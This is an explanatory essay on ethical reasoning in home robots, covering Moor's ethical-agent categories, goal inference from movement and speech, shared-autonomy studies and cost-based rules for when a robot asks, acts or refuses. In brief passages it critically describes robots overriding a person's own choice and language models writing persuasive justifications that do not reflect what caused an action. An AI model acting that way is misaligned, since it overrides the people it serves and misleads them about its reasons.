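# Ethical reasoning in embodied robots: interpreting human needs and intentions, and whether a machine can act compassionately

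## What it means for a robot to reason about ethics

Machine ethics is the study of how machines could take moral considerations into account when they act. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop coined the name in a 1987 magazine article, where he argued that intelligent machines will embody values whether or not their programmers intend it, so people should think about those values openly. Researchers held a first symposium on the subject in 2005.

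Machine ethics applies when some of the ethical reasoning, or something that stands in for it, has to happen inside the machine. A robot carrying hot tea towards someone half asleep, for example, needs some way to decide whether to hand over the cup. People easily confuse machine ethics with the ethics of how humans design, use and treat robots, which covers questions such as whether a care home should replace its night staff with machines. People do all the reasoning about those questions. The term "robot ethics" adds to the confusion because it usually means the ethics of how humans use robots, but some philosophers apply it to the machine's own decisions.

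An embodied robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically, with some choice about how. A machine that can find a cup in an unfamiliar kitchen and bring it to someone fits this definition, while an arm that repeats one weld all day barely does.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

The philosopher James Moor's 2009 paper *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* sorts machines by how much of the ethics takes place inside them. The lowest category is the ethical-impact agent, any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's robot example is the mechanical camel jockey in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety, as when a cash machine checks the balance before paying out. A robot that halts whenever a person comes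 within a set distance is also an implicit ethical agent, because its engineers designed it to avoid harm even though it has no representation of harm itself.

An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable course of action when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that has to decide whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, can do this too and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about something) and free will. A robot would qualify if it brought someone a blanket because it was aware that she was cold and freely wanted her to be warm. No such robot exists, and Moor did not expect one in the foreseeable future, if ever.

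He recommended aiming for explicit agents because he considered built-in reflexes too limited and full agency too ambitious a goal. He answered the objection that nothing can do ethics without consciousness or free will by pointing out that a chess program has neither, yet plays well because it receives adequate information and processes it well. The analogy seems sound for choosing the right action, but it is weaker when an action's worth depends partly on its motive, as with comforting someone.

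Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lack common sense and cope badly in open, unpredictable places. That objection is weaker now that engineers run robots on foundation models, large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses, such as language or vision-language models. Hindustan Times' December 2026 article *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think* describes OpenAI's language model Astra, which OpenAI did not design for the physical world, teaching itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge once someone had connected it to a robotic arm. Such models have a good deal of everyday knowledge, but it is unclear how dependably they apply it in a real kitchen.

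Other points in the essay have lasted better. Moor worried that robots without empathy would overlook what people need, and suggested giving them a theory of human needs instead, including which behaviour to watch for. Goal inference, or estimating what a person is trying to achieve from what they do and say, is a version of that proposal. Moor also separated competence from permission. A robot might be able to choose someone's next meal, but she could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, under which a robot may not let a human come to harm through inaction, lacks that distinction. A robot assistant that followed it would interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans contain some risk.

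Moor suggested testing a robot's ethical competence by asking it to justify its decisions and judging whether its justifications were as good as a thoughtful person's. This test seemed more convincing in 2009 than it does now, because a language model can write a persuasive justification for almost any choice, and the justification may not describe what caused the robot to act.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as if it had beliefs, desires and goals, whether or not it really has them. When applied to a robot, verbs such as "infer" and "choose" can be read in only this limited sense.

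### The layers of a current robot

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models released in July 2026, is a convenient example. Carolina Parada (2026) names most of its parts in the company's own account, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*.

A robot first gathers data from cameras on its head and often its wrists, perhaps from microphones, and from sensors in its joints that measure position and force. This data goes to a planner model, which interprets instructions, plans the steps and directs whatever system moves the robot. In the Gemini Robotics family, the planner is Gemini Robotics ER 2 ("ER" stands for embodied reasoning). It talks with the person, observes the room and tracks progress until the task is done.

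The planner passes each step to a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, or on simpler robots to a conventional controller that engineers have programmed by hand. In Parada's demonstration, a humanoid called Apollo 2 is asked to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf. It walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the correct bin. A smaller model in the family runs on the robot's own hardware without a network, so a lost connection need not interrupt the robot while it is carrying something like a kettle.

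The layer underneath consists of safety stops: limits on speed and force, an emergency cut-off, and a halt when someone comes too close. Engineers have traditionally kept these simple and separate so that they still work when more complex systems fail. Parada reports that, alongside traditional physical safety measures, the planner model can now trigger a stop when it detects a person nearby. Google DeepMind has also built a benchmark that measures, among other things, whether the planner asks for human help when it is uncertain.

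In Moor's terms, the safety stop makes the robot an implicit ethical agent. If any part makes it an explicit one, it is the planner, which combines information about the person, the request and the possible harm. A vision-language-action model can move smoothly while doing something dangerous, such as carrying a full kettle to a toddler, so skilled movement is not evidence of ethical reasoning.

### What a body changes

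Francesco Stella, co-founder of the Swiss manufacturer Embodied AI, says in a company press release (2026) that people can review and reject a model's output on a screen, whereas a robot's wrong actions have immediate and irreversible physical consequences. His company sells robots, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the point is hard to dispute.

Whether a robot harms someone depends partly on its mechanics. NEO, a home humanoid from the American company 1X, is 168 centimetres tall and weighs 30 kilograms, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article of November 2026. 1X gave it a soft body in a knitted suit to make contact with people safer. Even so, a 30-kilogram robot falling on a frail person will hurt them, whatever action its software had planned.

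Robots also have little time to decide. Parada describes tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, or roughly one a second, which is too many for a person to approve one by one. Whether the help is decent or frightening depends largely on these decisions, such as how fast the arm approaches or whether the gripper keeps hold of the cup until the person's hand is steady.

The robot also can't always rely on stopping as a safe default. If it stops while helping someone out of a chair, that person may be worse off than if it had never started. Stopping automatically whenever a person comes close also interferes with nearly everything a helper does, since even handing someone a glass requires being within their reach.

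A robot in a home can see the pill box, the post and the unmade bed. Owners of NEO can mark rooms as off limits, but SMARTmania points out that the robot then never enters a forbidden bathroom, even to clean it. The bathroom may be where an old person most needs help, though.

### Deployment in late 2026

Most working robots are still single-purpose industrial machines, and *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) counts around 5 million of them. Humanoids are few but growing in number. Makers shipped about 2,500 in 2024, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) puts shipments in the first half of 2026 above 22,000.

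Market researchers disagree on the number. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives one firm's estimate of about 19,100 for the same six months, while 聯合新聞網's *大陸人形機器人出貨 占全球78%* (2026), a Taiwanese report, cites another firm's estimate of 36,000. The firms presumably differ in part over what counts as a humanoid. Projections for the whole year range from just over 50,000 to the 82,000 that Rachman and colleagues quote. IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026) reported on 4 December that Counterpoint's running total had passed 38,000 by the end of September, so the lower projections seem more accurate, at least by Counterpoint's count.

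Few of these machines look after people. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60 per cent of them went to entertainment, research and the production of training data in the first half of the year. Service and guide work took roughly 19 per cent, manufacturing 13 and warehouses 5. That leaves about 3 per cent at most for all other uses, and the breakdown has no category for homes. Growth since then has come from settings such as theme parks, shops and reception desks, while IT之家 describes factory and warehouse use as still at the proof-of-concept stage. Robots are also still commonly kept physically apart from people. Agility Robotics has its humanoid Digit at nine customer sites, and *Производитель гуманоидных роботов Agility Robotics выходит на Nasdaq* (2026) reports that the earlier models need safety fencing. Agility expects to start delivering a version that can work without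 fencing in the first half of 2027.

Robots are being tested in homes, usually with a person helping to control them. Tau Robotics cleans flats in San Francisco with humanoids. In August, Live Science's *Would you trust a humanoid robot with your household chores?* reported a price of $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 homes. By November, according to TecnoAndroid's *Tau Robotics, umanoidi che puliscono casa gratis a San Francisco*, the service was free and by invitation, and its eight robots had worked about 160 hours and done nearly 100 cleanings. Human operators steer the robots in real time through their cameras, with help from AI. Menow's *Ces robots font le ménage chez de vrais clients* adds that an operator can let the robot do a task alone and then take back control, and that a supervisor comes along to the flat. The cleanings are decent evidence of how well the motors and grippers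 work, but they reveal little about the robots' judgement because the operators supplied most of it.

NEO, which costs around $20,000, follows a similar pattern. 1X (2026) announced in April that production had begun and that it planned the first customer shipments for 2026. In November, SMARTmania was still writing about the first owners in the future tense. The robot will do only basic chores by itself, with cooking blocked at first, and owners can book a 1X employee in a virtual-reality headset to guide it through the rest. In an early press test, with a person controlling it throughout, NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

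Shen and Du (2026) report in *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* that GigaAI's SeeLight S1 served breakfast in under eight minutes in a model flat, and that a first batch of 100 had entered household testing. A day later, People's Daily Online reported in *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) that the 100 robots would go to households from the third quarter. The second account is more specific about timing, so it is probably the better guide to the state of the trials in June.

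The sources disagree about dexterity. Rachman and colleagues hold that mechanical hands fall far short of human ones, while Hindustan Times reports that the best match or surpass them. Both could be right if one is describing what a hand can do under good control and the other is describing the hardware alone. Parada, who has every reason to judge the technology favorably, reports a five-fingered hand that ties knots and seals a ziplock bag, but still treats human-level dexterity as a goal.

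Reliability is the harder problem. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. In a flat, most of those would be minor, such as a dropped sock or a second try at a door handle, but the robot cannot control which movements go wrong.

### An evening in a flat

Discussions of helpful robots conflate empathy, compassion and care. Empathy is recognising, and on some accounts sharing, what another being feels. Compassion is concern about another's suffering together with a motive to relieve it, so someone who weeps at the news and then changes the channel has shown only empathy. Care is the practice of noticing and meeting someone's needs, whatever the carer feels. A nurse at the end of a double shift may feel very little and still provide care by turning a patient gently and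 on time.

One imaginary case combines these difficulties. A robot works in the flat of an 82-year-old woman with mild memory loss. It has two arms, cameras, a planner model, a vision-language-action model and a safety stop. Unlike Tau's machines, it has no operator steering it. One evening the woman reaches towards the counter, where a kettle stands next to her pill box, and asks, "Could you get that for me?" The robot brings the pill box and offers her the evening tablet. She refuses it, then begins to cry.

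Within a couple of minutes the robot has had to settle all of the following:

- whether her hand was heading for the kettle or the pill box, while the hand was still moving and the robot's own arm was perhaps in the way
- what "that" meant, and whether to ask her or simply fetch something
- whether the thing she asked for is the thing she needs, given that she may have forgotten taking a tablet an hour ago, or forgotten that the kettle has just boiled
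- how to weigh a possible scald or a missed dose against her wish to do things for herself in her own kitchen
- what to do about the refusal: accept it, explain what the tablet is for, try again later, or tell someone, and if so whom
- how to respond to the crying, when coming closer might comfort her or frighten her, and whether any response it has could count as compassion
- how much of its own uncertainty to show her

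A mistake near the top of the list leads to mistakes further down. If she was reaching for the kettle all along, she never asked for the tablet, and a robot that interprets her refusal as a change of mind is wrong. She may be crying because she wanted tea and the robot keeps handing her medicine.

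## Working out what a person is trying to do from how they move

The woman's hand is moving towards the counter, and the robot has perhaps a second to estimate whether she is reaching for the kettle or the pill box. People constantly make guesses like this, and psychologists think they do it by assuming that someone who wants a thing moves towards it roughly efficiently. Most methods for robots make the same assumption. The robot can then compare the possible goals and pick the one that best explains the movement.

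Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs back the way she came. She may be moving erratically, have changed her mind, or have finished an errand such as posting a letter. Inferring her goal from her actions is called inverse planning, because it reverses the process of planning actions to reach a goal. Infants seem to manage a simple form of it, since by six to 12 months they expect even a moving shape on a screen to take the efficient route to its goal.

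### The formula

For a reaching hand, the calculation fits on one line:

posterior of a goal ∝ prior × exp(−b × extra cost)

The prior is the probability of the goal before she moved, and the posterior is its probability given her movement. The extra cost is how much longer the observed path is than the best path to that goal. Because the hand has not arrived yet, the robot adds the distance covered so far to the shortest remaining distance to the goal, then subtracts the shortest distance from the hand's starting point to the goal. The number b represents how efficiently the robot expects her to move. ∝ means "is proportional to", so the robot does the calculation for every goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

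*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) predicts what a person wants using work by Ziebart and colleagues. Ziebart showed that if a model has to keep its worst prediction errors as small as possible, the probability of a path falls exponentially with its cost. Without subtracting the cost of the best path, an object at the far end of the counter would seem a less likely goal just because it is far away.

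Suppose the robot gives the kettle a prior of 0.7 and the pill box 0.3, because she makes tea most evenings. Her hand then takes a path that is 0.8 metres longer than it needed to be for the kettle, but only 0.1 metres longer than it needed to be for the pill box. With b at 2 per metre, the sums are:

- kettle: 0.7 × exp(−2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.7 × 0.202 ≈ 0.141
- pill box: 0.3 × exp(−2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.3 × 0.819 ≈ 0.246

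Dividing each by their total of 0.387 gives about 0.37 for the kettle and 0.63 for the pill box. The movement has outweighed her habit, though not by much. Even if every number here is right, a robot that acted on this estimate would bring the wrong thing more than a third of the time. Whether it should act or ask her therefore depends on how serious a mistake would be.

The result is sensitive to b, which nobody can measure from a person's arm movement. With b at 0.5 per metre, the kettle is still the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.62. At 10 per metre, the pill box has a probability above 0.99. The two are equally likely at about 1.2, so two engineers with the same video and slightly different values of b could build robots that fetch different things.

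The layout of the counter also limits what the robot can learn. The extra path for one object can exceed the extra path for the other by at most twice the distance between them, so the numbers above are only possible if the kettle and the pill box are at least 35 centimetres apart. If they were 10 centimetres apart, even the most revealing movement would leave the kettle's probability at about 0.61 with b at 2. The robot would learn very little from her hand and would have to rely on her habits.

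### How closely the model matches people

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues showed them an animated dot moving through a simple maze and told them it was an intelligent alien with a goal. In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short clips. Each clip paused partway, and they rated how likely the alien was to be heading for each of three marked places. In the second, another 16 people watched a whole path and then judged which place the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched an alien reach its goal one or more times and then predicted its route from a new starting point.

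The researchers compared these judgements with those of four models. In the first, the dot had a single fixed goal. In the second, its goal could change along the way, and in the third, it could make a stop on the way to a final goal. The fourth was a crude rule that used only the dot's latest step and took the goal to be whatever the dot had moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model's judgements and the participants', where 1 would be a perfect match.

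| Model | Judging during the movement | Judging afterwards | Predicting a new route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest step only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The crude rule scored 0.96 on the same clips, so the 0.97 is not strong evidence for inverse planning. On most paths the dot simply heads for one place, and any sensible method gets that right. Better evidence comes from clips that the researchers designed to separate the models. In some of them, the dot went round a wall even though a gap in it offered a shortcut to place B. Its latest steps then fitted A and B equally well, but participants rated A nearly twice as likely, presumably because an alien that wanted B would have used the gap. Inverse planning reproduces this preference for A, which the crude rule misses.

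No single model performed best in all three experiments. The model that allowed the goal to change worked best when people were judging the dot's goal at a given moment, but it predicted new routes poorly because it treated every regular detour as another change of goal. A robot that learns someone's routines would need to represent both changes of goal and regular detours.

The experiments also measured agreement with human observers rather than accuracy, because the researchers drew the paths themselves and the dots had no real intentions to infer. A maze seen from above, with three labelled destinations, is much simpler than a kitchen.

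### Helping before the goal is certain

Javdani and colleagues found that a robot often helps too late if it waits until it is nearly sure of a person's goal, an approach they call predict-then-act. In one of their experiments, people used a joystick to guide a robot arm with a fork towards one of three bites of food. A predict-then-act system took 29.4 seconds on average to become confident enough to assist, and it assisted for only 31 per cent of the time.

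Their alternative is a form of shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot act together towards the person's goal. For each movement it could make, the robot estimates how much work would then remain to reach each possible goal. It averages these estimates, weighted by how likely each goal is, and chooses the movement with the lowest average. It does this 50 times a second. This lets the robot help while it is still unsure of the goal. For example, the fork must point downwards for every bite of food, so the robot can turn it straight away, before it knows which bite the person wants. If the arm is exactly halfway between two objects, no sideways movement helps with both, and the robot leaves the choice to the person.

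Finding the best action under this uncertainty takes too much computation, so the researchers used a shortcut called hindsight optimization. The robot calculates as if it will learn the person's goal at the next step. This makes the problem manageable, but it also means the robot never does anything just to find out what the person wants, such as asking.

Javdani and colleagues also had to avoid a feedback loop. If the robot predicts that someone wants the cup and moves the arm towards it, the arm's new position looks like further evidence for that prediction, even though the robot caused the movement. They therefore update the probabilities only from the person's joystick input.

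They compared this method with predict-then-act in three studies. In the first, ten people with experience in robotics picked up objects from a table. With early help, they were faster and used the joystick less, but felt less in control. Their average rating was 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer predict-then-act) to 7 (prefer early help), although with ten people this preference was not statistically significant. One participant got quicker with practice but still disliked "feeling it has a mind of its own".

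The feeding study used a harder task, and its results were more favourable to early help. In it, 23 able-bodied people tried early help, predict-then-act, steering the arm unaided, and full autonomy. With early help, they speared their chosen bite faster and more often than with predict-then-act or unaided control. They also liked early help more than predict-then-act. Full autonomy was the fastest, but the robot picked the bite itself, and one person complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted. On average, people ranked unaided control above full autonomy even though it was slower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

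People therefore seem to accept help more readily when the task is difficult. Positioning a fork with a two-way joystick and a button for switching modes is tedious, whereas grasping a cup with two joysticks is easy enough that people may notice the interference more than the benefit. Even in the feeding study, though, people felt less in control with every increase in the robot's share of the work. Sometimes the robot located a bite slightly wrongly, and when the person nudged the fork to correct it, the robot kept moving the fork back.

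The third study is closest to the situation in the flat, because the woman is moving her own hand and the robot has separate arms. The researchers had 28 people tie ribbons round boxes while a robot stamped the same boxes. The robot had to work out which box the person would take next and choose a different one. With the new method, people spent less time waiting and less time with the robot's hand within eight centimetres of theirs. The results for total time were mixed, partly because the predict-then-act robot could use a better motion planner once it had chosen a box.

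In the kitchen, the equivalent of turning the fork early might be for the robot to move a chair out of the woman's way or keep its arm clear of the counter. Both help whichever object she wants. Lifting the kettle helps only if she wants the kettle, and it creates a danger if she is reaching past it for her pills.

### Showing the robot's own goal

The woman also has to work out what the robot is doing. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion, a distinction that goes back to work by Dragan and colleagues. Predictable motion is what someone would expect if they already knew the robot's goal, usually a short and direct path. Legible motion helps someone who doesn't know the goal guess it early, usually by exaggerating the movement.

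A robot can apply inverse planning to its own movements to make its goal clear. According to *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026), the standard approach assumes that an observer will pick the goal the robot's path so far would reach most efficiently. The robot can then calculate how probable its true goal would look to that observer and adjust its path in small steps to raise that probability. An arm reaching for the pill box would swing out on the side away from the kettle, which lengthens the path slightly but makes the kettle look like an unlikely goal from the start.

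Dragan and colleagues found that people inferred a robot's goal faster and more accurately from legible motion. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility* also cites studies in which legible motion improved people's comfort, trust and sense of safety. In the flat, it would let the woman correct the robot early. If she sees the arm heading for the pill box, she can say "no, the kettle" before it gets there.

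This only works if she can see the exaggeration. A curve that is obvious from the side may be invisible to someone sitting behind the arm. *SLOT-V* (2022) describes one solution that projects the path and the possible goals onto a plane facing the observer and calculates legibility there, accounting for anything that blocks the view. A wide swing also takes up space, which is a problem beside a hot kettle. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) lists other ways for robots to signal what they are about to do, including gaze cues, lights, screens and augmented-reality overlays.

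A helper robot often has no goal of its own, so the person needs to know what the robot thinks *they* want. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes showing this through the robot's movement. The direction of the robot's assistance shows which goal it has inferred, and the amount of control it takes shows how confident it is. Hesitant movement would then indicate low confidence, and seems easier to interpret than a percentage on a screen.

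### Gaze and vision-language models

Path length leaves out nearly everything a human observer would use to infer a goal, such as what the objects are for. Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can supply some of that knowledge. *CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person steering a robot that is holding a jar of pasta. The jar is closer to a laptop than to a cooking pot, but the person probably wants to pour the pasta into the pot.

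The system uses the robot's camera while a person steers the robot. One vision-language model lists plausible actions for the scene, such as pouring the pasta into the pot. Another chooses from that list based on the recent movement. The system makes this choice several times in parallel and suggests an action only if enough of the answers agree, then waits for the person to confirm it. Removing the agreement check led to more wrong predictions.

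Thirteen able-bodied people used a wheeled robot with two arms for three household-style tasks, each with several steps. They completed 88.9 per cent of the tasks with Casper and 76.4 per cent without any help. Both older kinds of assistance were worse than none. People completed 40.3 per cent of the tasks with a system that guessed the goal from distance alone, and 45 per cent with one that used Bayesian inference, the same family of methods as the formula above. The comparison is a little unfair to inverse planning in general, because the Bayesian system used only the distance from the gripper to each object. But in a separate test, a second version that also modelled the person's joystick movements did about as well as the first, so better modelling of the movement alone may not be enough.

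Gaze is another source of evidence, since people usually look at things before they reach for them. Measuring where someone is looking is now fairly reliable, but working out what they want to do with the object is harder. In *GEAR* (2025), a study of gaze in joint assembly work, 15 people each stared at a peg for four seconds, and the eye tracker placed their gaze within the box around the peg with high probability.

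In *Intent at a Glance*, Tay, Yan and colleagues (2026) combined smart glasses with a vision-language model. Their system, GAMMA, finds where a person's gaze rests for at least two seconds, marks those places in order on an image from the robot's camera, and uses the model to infer the intended action. For example, someone who looks at a coffee pod and then at a coffee machine probably wants the pod put in the machine.

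The best model, a version of Gemini Pro, was right in 94 per cent of 30 tabletop scenes set up in the laboratory. In 45 scenes taken from recordings of robots in more varied places, it was right 73 per cent of the time, and the weakest model tested was right 37 per cent of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the drop between the laboratory and the more varied scenes matters more for a robot in someone's home, especially since the models only had to choose from ten given instructions in the varied scenes.

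Six students aged 20 to 28 then compared GAMMA with a panel of on-screen buttons that they operated by looking at them. GAMMA took less than half as much of their time and less mental effort. Four of the six still preferred the buttons, mostly because the buttons gave them more direct control and let them correct mistakes as they happened. GAMMA often identified what they wanted but then grasped the object badly. The study is tiny, but it fits with what Javdani and colleagues found about control.

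A two-second stare is also a slow signal, suited to someone deliberately giving the robot an instruction. A hand reaching across a kitchen counter often arrives sooner. People also differ in where they look when giving instructions. When Tay and colleagues recorded participants' natural gaze before explaining the system to them, its rules worked for five of the six, but the sixth kept glancing at the robot as well.

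### When the estimate goes wrong

The formula assigns probability only to the goals on its list. The woman might be reaching for the edge of the counter because she feels unsteady, but a robot that considers only the kettle and the pill box will divide all the probability between them. If her movement fits both equally badly, with an extra path of 1.5 metres for each, the posterior stays at 0.7 and 0.3, as it was before she moved. These probabilities would not show the robot that neither goal explains her movement well.

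One safeguard is to check how well the best goal fits before scaling the numbers to add up to 1. If every goal fits badly, the list is probably missing one. Another safeguard is to build a new list from each scene, as Casper does, but Casper lists only actions the robot can perform on objects it can see, which leaves out steadying oneself. Missing that goal may be the most worrying failure for an elderly user, because it is the one she most needs help with.

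In the simple version of the formula, tremor makes the path longer, but it adds the same amount to the extra path for every goal, so it cancels out when the goals are compared. Javdani and colleagues note that many methods compare only the starting and current positions, not the path between them. A rule that goes by the latest movement is much more vulnerable to tremor, because one jerk to the left makes whatever is on the left look like the goal.

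An impairment that pushes movement in a consistent direction is more serious. If a stiff shoulder makes the woman reach for everything in a wide arc to the right, and the pill box is on the right, her reach could give the same numbers as the worked example even though she wants the kettle. The robot should compare her path with the best path for her own body, which it could learn by watching her over time. Lowering b is a cruder fix. It stops the robot from reading too much into an odd movement, but also makes the robot slower to learn from a clear one. It isn't known how well either fix would work for the people who need it, since the participants in Casper, GAMMA and the feeding study were all healthy or able-bodied.

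When a person changes their mind, the robot has the opposite problem, because it must discount evidence that was correct when it arrived. Javdani and colleagues' framework assumes that the goal stays fixed. If the woman starts towards the kettle and then turns to the pill box, a robot using it keeps counting the first half of the movement against the pill box. Baker and colleagues handled this with a second number, the chance that the goal changes after any given step. At zero, the robot never discounts earlier steps, and at one it returns to the crude rule of following the latest step. A value of 0.25 best fitted their participants' judgements while watching a movement unfold, and 0.65 when looking back on it, so there is no obvious universal setting. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) is a more recent attempt to follow intentions that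 change while a person and a robot work together.

Memory loss adds a difficulty that none of these settings addresses. Baker and colleagues tested models that assume the person knows where everything is. They sketched a fuller version that would also infer the person's beliefs, but left it for later work. Someone with mild memory loss may reach for the shelf where her pill box was until last week. A robot using the simpler model would detect her hand moving away from the pill box and infer that she didn't want it.

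## Interpreting spoken requests and deciding when to ask

Still reaching towards the counter, the woman asks the robot, "Could you get that for me?" She wants something fetched, but "that" could be the kettle, the pill box or a cup behind them. Her request also leaves unclear what she wants the object for, whether she can wait, and how much she is permitting the robot to do. Asking for the pill box isn't the same as asking the robot to open it and hand her a tablet.

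*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) lists eight kinds of instruction that a robot should not carry out as given. One example, "Move that over there", is very close to the woman's request. In other cases the object is missing, several objects fit the description, or the choice depends on taste, as with "my favorite drink". The remaining kinds include impossible or contradictory requests and those with a false premise, such as turning off a monitor that is already off. Yeke and colleagues assume that the robot has no gesture or earlier conversation to use. The robot in the flat can use the woman's reaching hand to settle some of what her words leave open.

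### Combining words with movement

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, describe a system called CLIPS that uses both. It assumes that the person has a plan in mind for the two of them, carries out her own part, and occasionally mentions a piece of the robot's part. For each possible goal, the system works out efficient joint plans. It then estimates how well her movements fit each plan and how likely someone with that plan would be to use those words. A language model supplies the estimate for the words. In simplified form:

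posterior of a goal ∝ prior × probability of her movements × probability of her words

In the earlier example, her habits and movement gave the kettle a probability of 0.37 and the pill box 0.63. "Could you get that for me?" fits both about equally well, so her words don't change the estimate. Suppose she had instead asked "Could you pour that for me?", and the language model rated this as 30 times more likely from someone who wanted the kettle than from someone who wanted the pill box. The kettle's weight would be 0.37 × 30 = 11.1 against 0.63 for the pill box, which gives the kettle a probability of about 0.95.

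The method can also fill in details that nobody mentioned. In one simulated household task, a person puts three plates on a table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She doesn't say how many, but a plan for three place settings needs three of each. In a puzzle game with locked doors, a player asks for one red key when the plan requires two, and CLIPS collects both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles and 25 household problems. In the puzzles, it gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 using words alone and 0.31 using movement alone. The household figures were 0.63, 0.37 and 0.25. They also showed the puzzles to 100 people, whose average judgements closely matched those of CLIPS (a correlation of 0.93). The results for how much CLIPS helped are less convincing, because the person it helped was simulated and followed the kind of joint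 plan CLIPS assumes, while real people change their minds and forget what they were doing.

Like Javdani and colleagues' joystick system, CLIPS never asks people what they want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave asking questions to future work. They also point out that CLIPS evaluates every possible goal and plan, which becomes unmanageable when there are many, as there would be in a real home.

### Plausible defaults

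Many newer planner models take in the request and the scene and write a plan, without keeping a list of goals with probabilities. Because training teaches a language model to produce likely text, it tends to fill any gap in the request with whatever is usual. This is often what the person wants. Someone who asks for a spoon, for example, will normally be happy with any clean one. For this reason, *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), a study of when robots should act, ask or refuse, leaves choices between interchangeable tableware out of its ambiguous test cases.

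A default becomes a problem when the gap it fills matters, because the model may sound equally confident either way. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot asked to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. Picking the metal bowl could start a fire. *CLARA* (2026) reports that vision-language models without specific guidance overestimate how well they understand vague commands. When the old woman in the flat reached towards a pill box in the evening, the robot brought the box and offered her the tablet, which is a plausible default.

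One solution is to forbid the robot from guessing. The household robot in *CIRRA* (2026) checks whether each action in a request matches exactly one of its skills and has a known location. If either check fails, it asks the person and offers some options. This would prevent some dangerous guesses, but the robot would also ask about details that any visitor could work out.

### When a question is worth its cost

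A better rule takes the consequences of a mistake into account. The robot should act if the chance of error multiplied by the cost of the error is below the cost of asking. If it brings the pill box, it has a 0.37 chance of being wrong. With the cost of a question set at 1:

- a harmless mix-up costing 2 gives 0.37 × 2 = 0.74, so the robot should act
- the wrong pills costing 20 give 0.37 × 20 = 7.4, so it should ask

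With these numbers, the robot can therefore act on a harmless choice even when it is nearly 50 per cent likely to be wrong, but it must get the chance of error below 5 per cent before acting on a guess about medicine. Whoever chooses the numbers is making an ethical judgement about how much annoyance to accept for a given reduction in risk.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version of the rule. Its system estimates how much the answer to a question would improve its decision, averaged over the possible answers, and asks only if this improvement outweighs the burden on the user. A question has no value if every possible answer would lead to the same action, however uncertain the system is. If the woman wants a cup and the robot can't tell which of two identical cups she means, it should bring either one.

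Dong and colleagues compared this method with a common alternative, asking whenever the system's confidence falls below a fixed level. One test mixed a low-stakes game of guessing animals with medical diagnosis, where a correct answer earned ten times as many points. With a small penalty for each question, their method scored 14.14 points and the best fixed level scored 11.49. All their tests involved software agents, so the results don't show how well a robot could estimate how serious a physical mistake would be.

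The simple rule also assumes that the person will answer correctly. If she might not, the expected loss from asking is the loss from the question itself plus the expected loss from the remaining errors. Suppose her answer would still leave a 0.2 chance of bringing the wrong pills. The expected loss from asking is then 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5, which is still lower than the 7.4 from guessing. But if her answer is no more reliable than the robot's guess, the expected loss from asking rises to 8.4, and the robot probably shouldn't ask or act on its guess.

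Derner's system includes refusal as a third option. It estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, then picks the response with the lowest expected cost from this table:

| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry it out | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With these penalties, a robot deciding whether an instruction is clear or ambiguous should carry it out only if it is more than 83 per cent sure that the instruction is clear. If the choice is between clear and unsafe, it needs to be almost 95 per cent sure that the instruction is clear.

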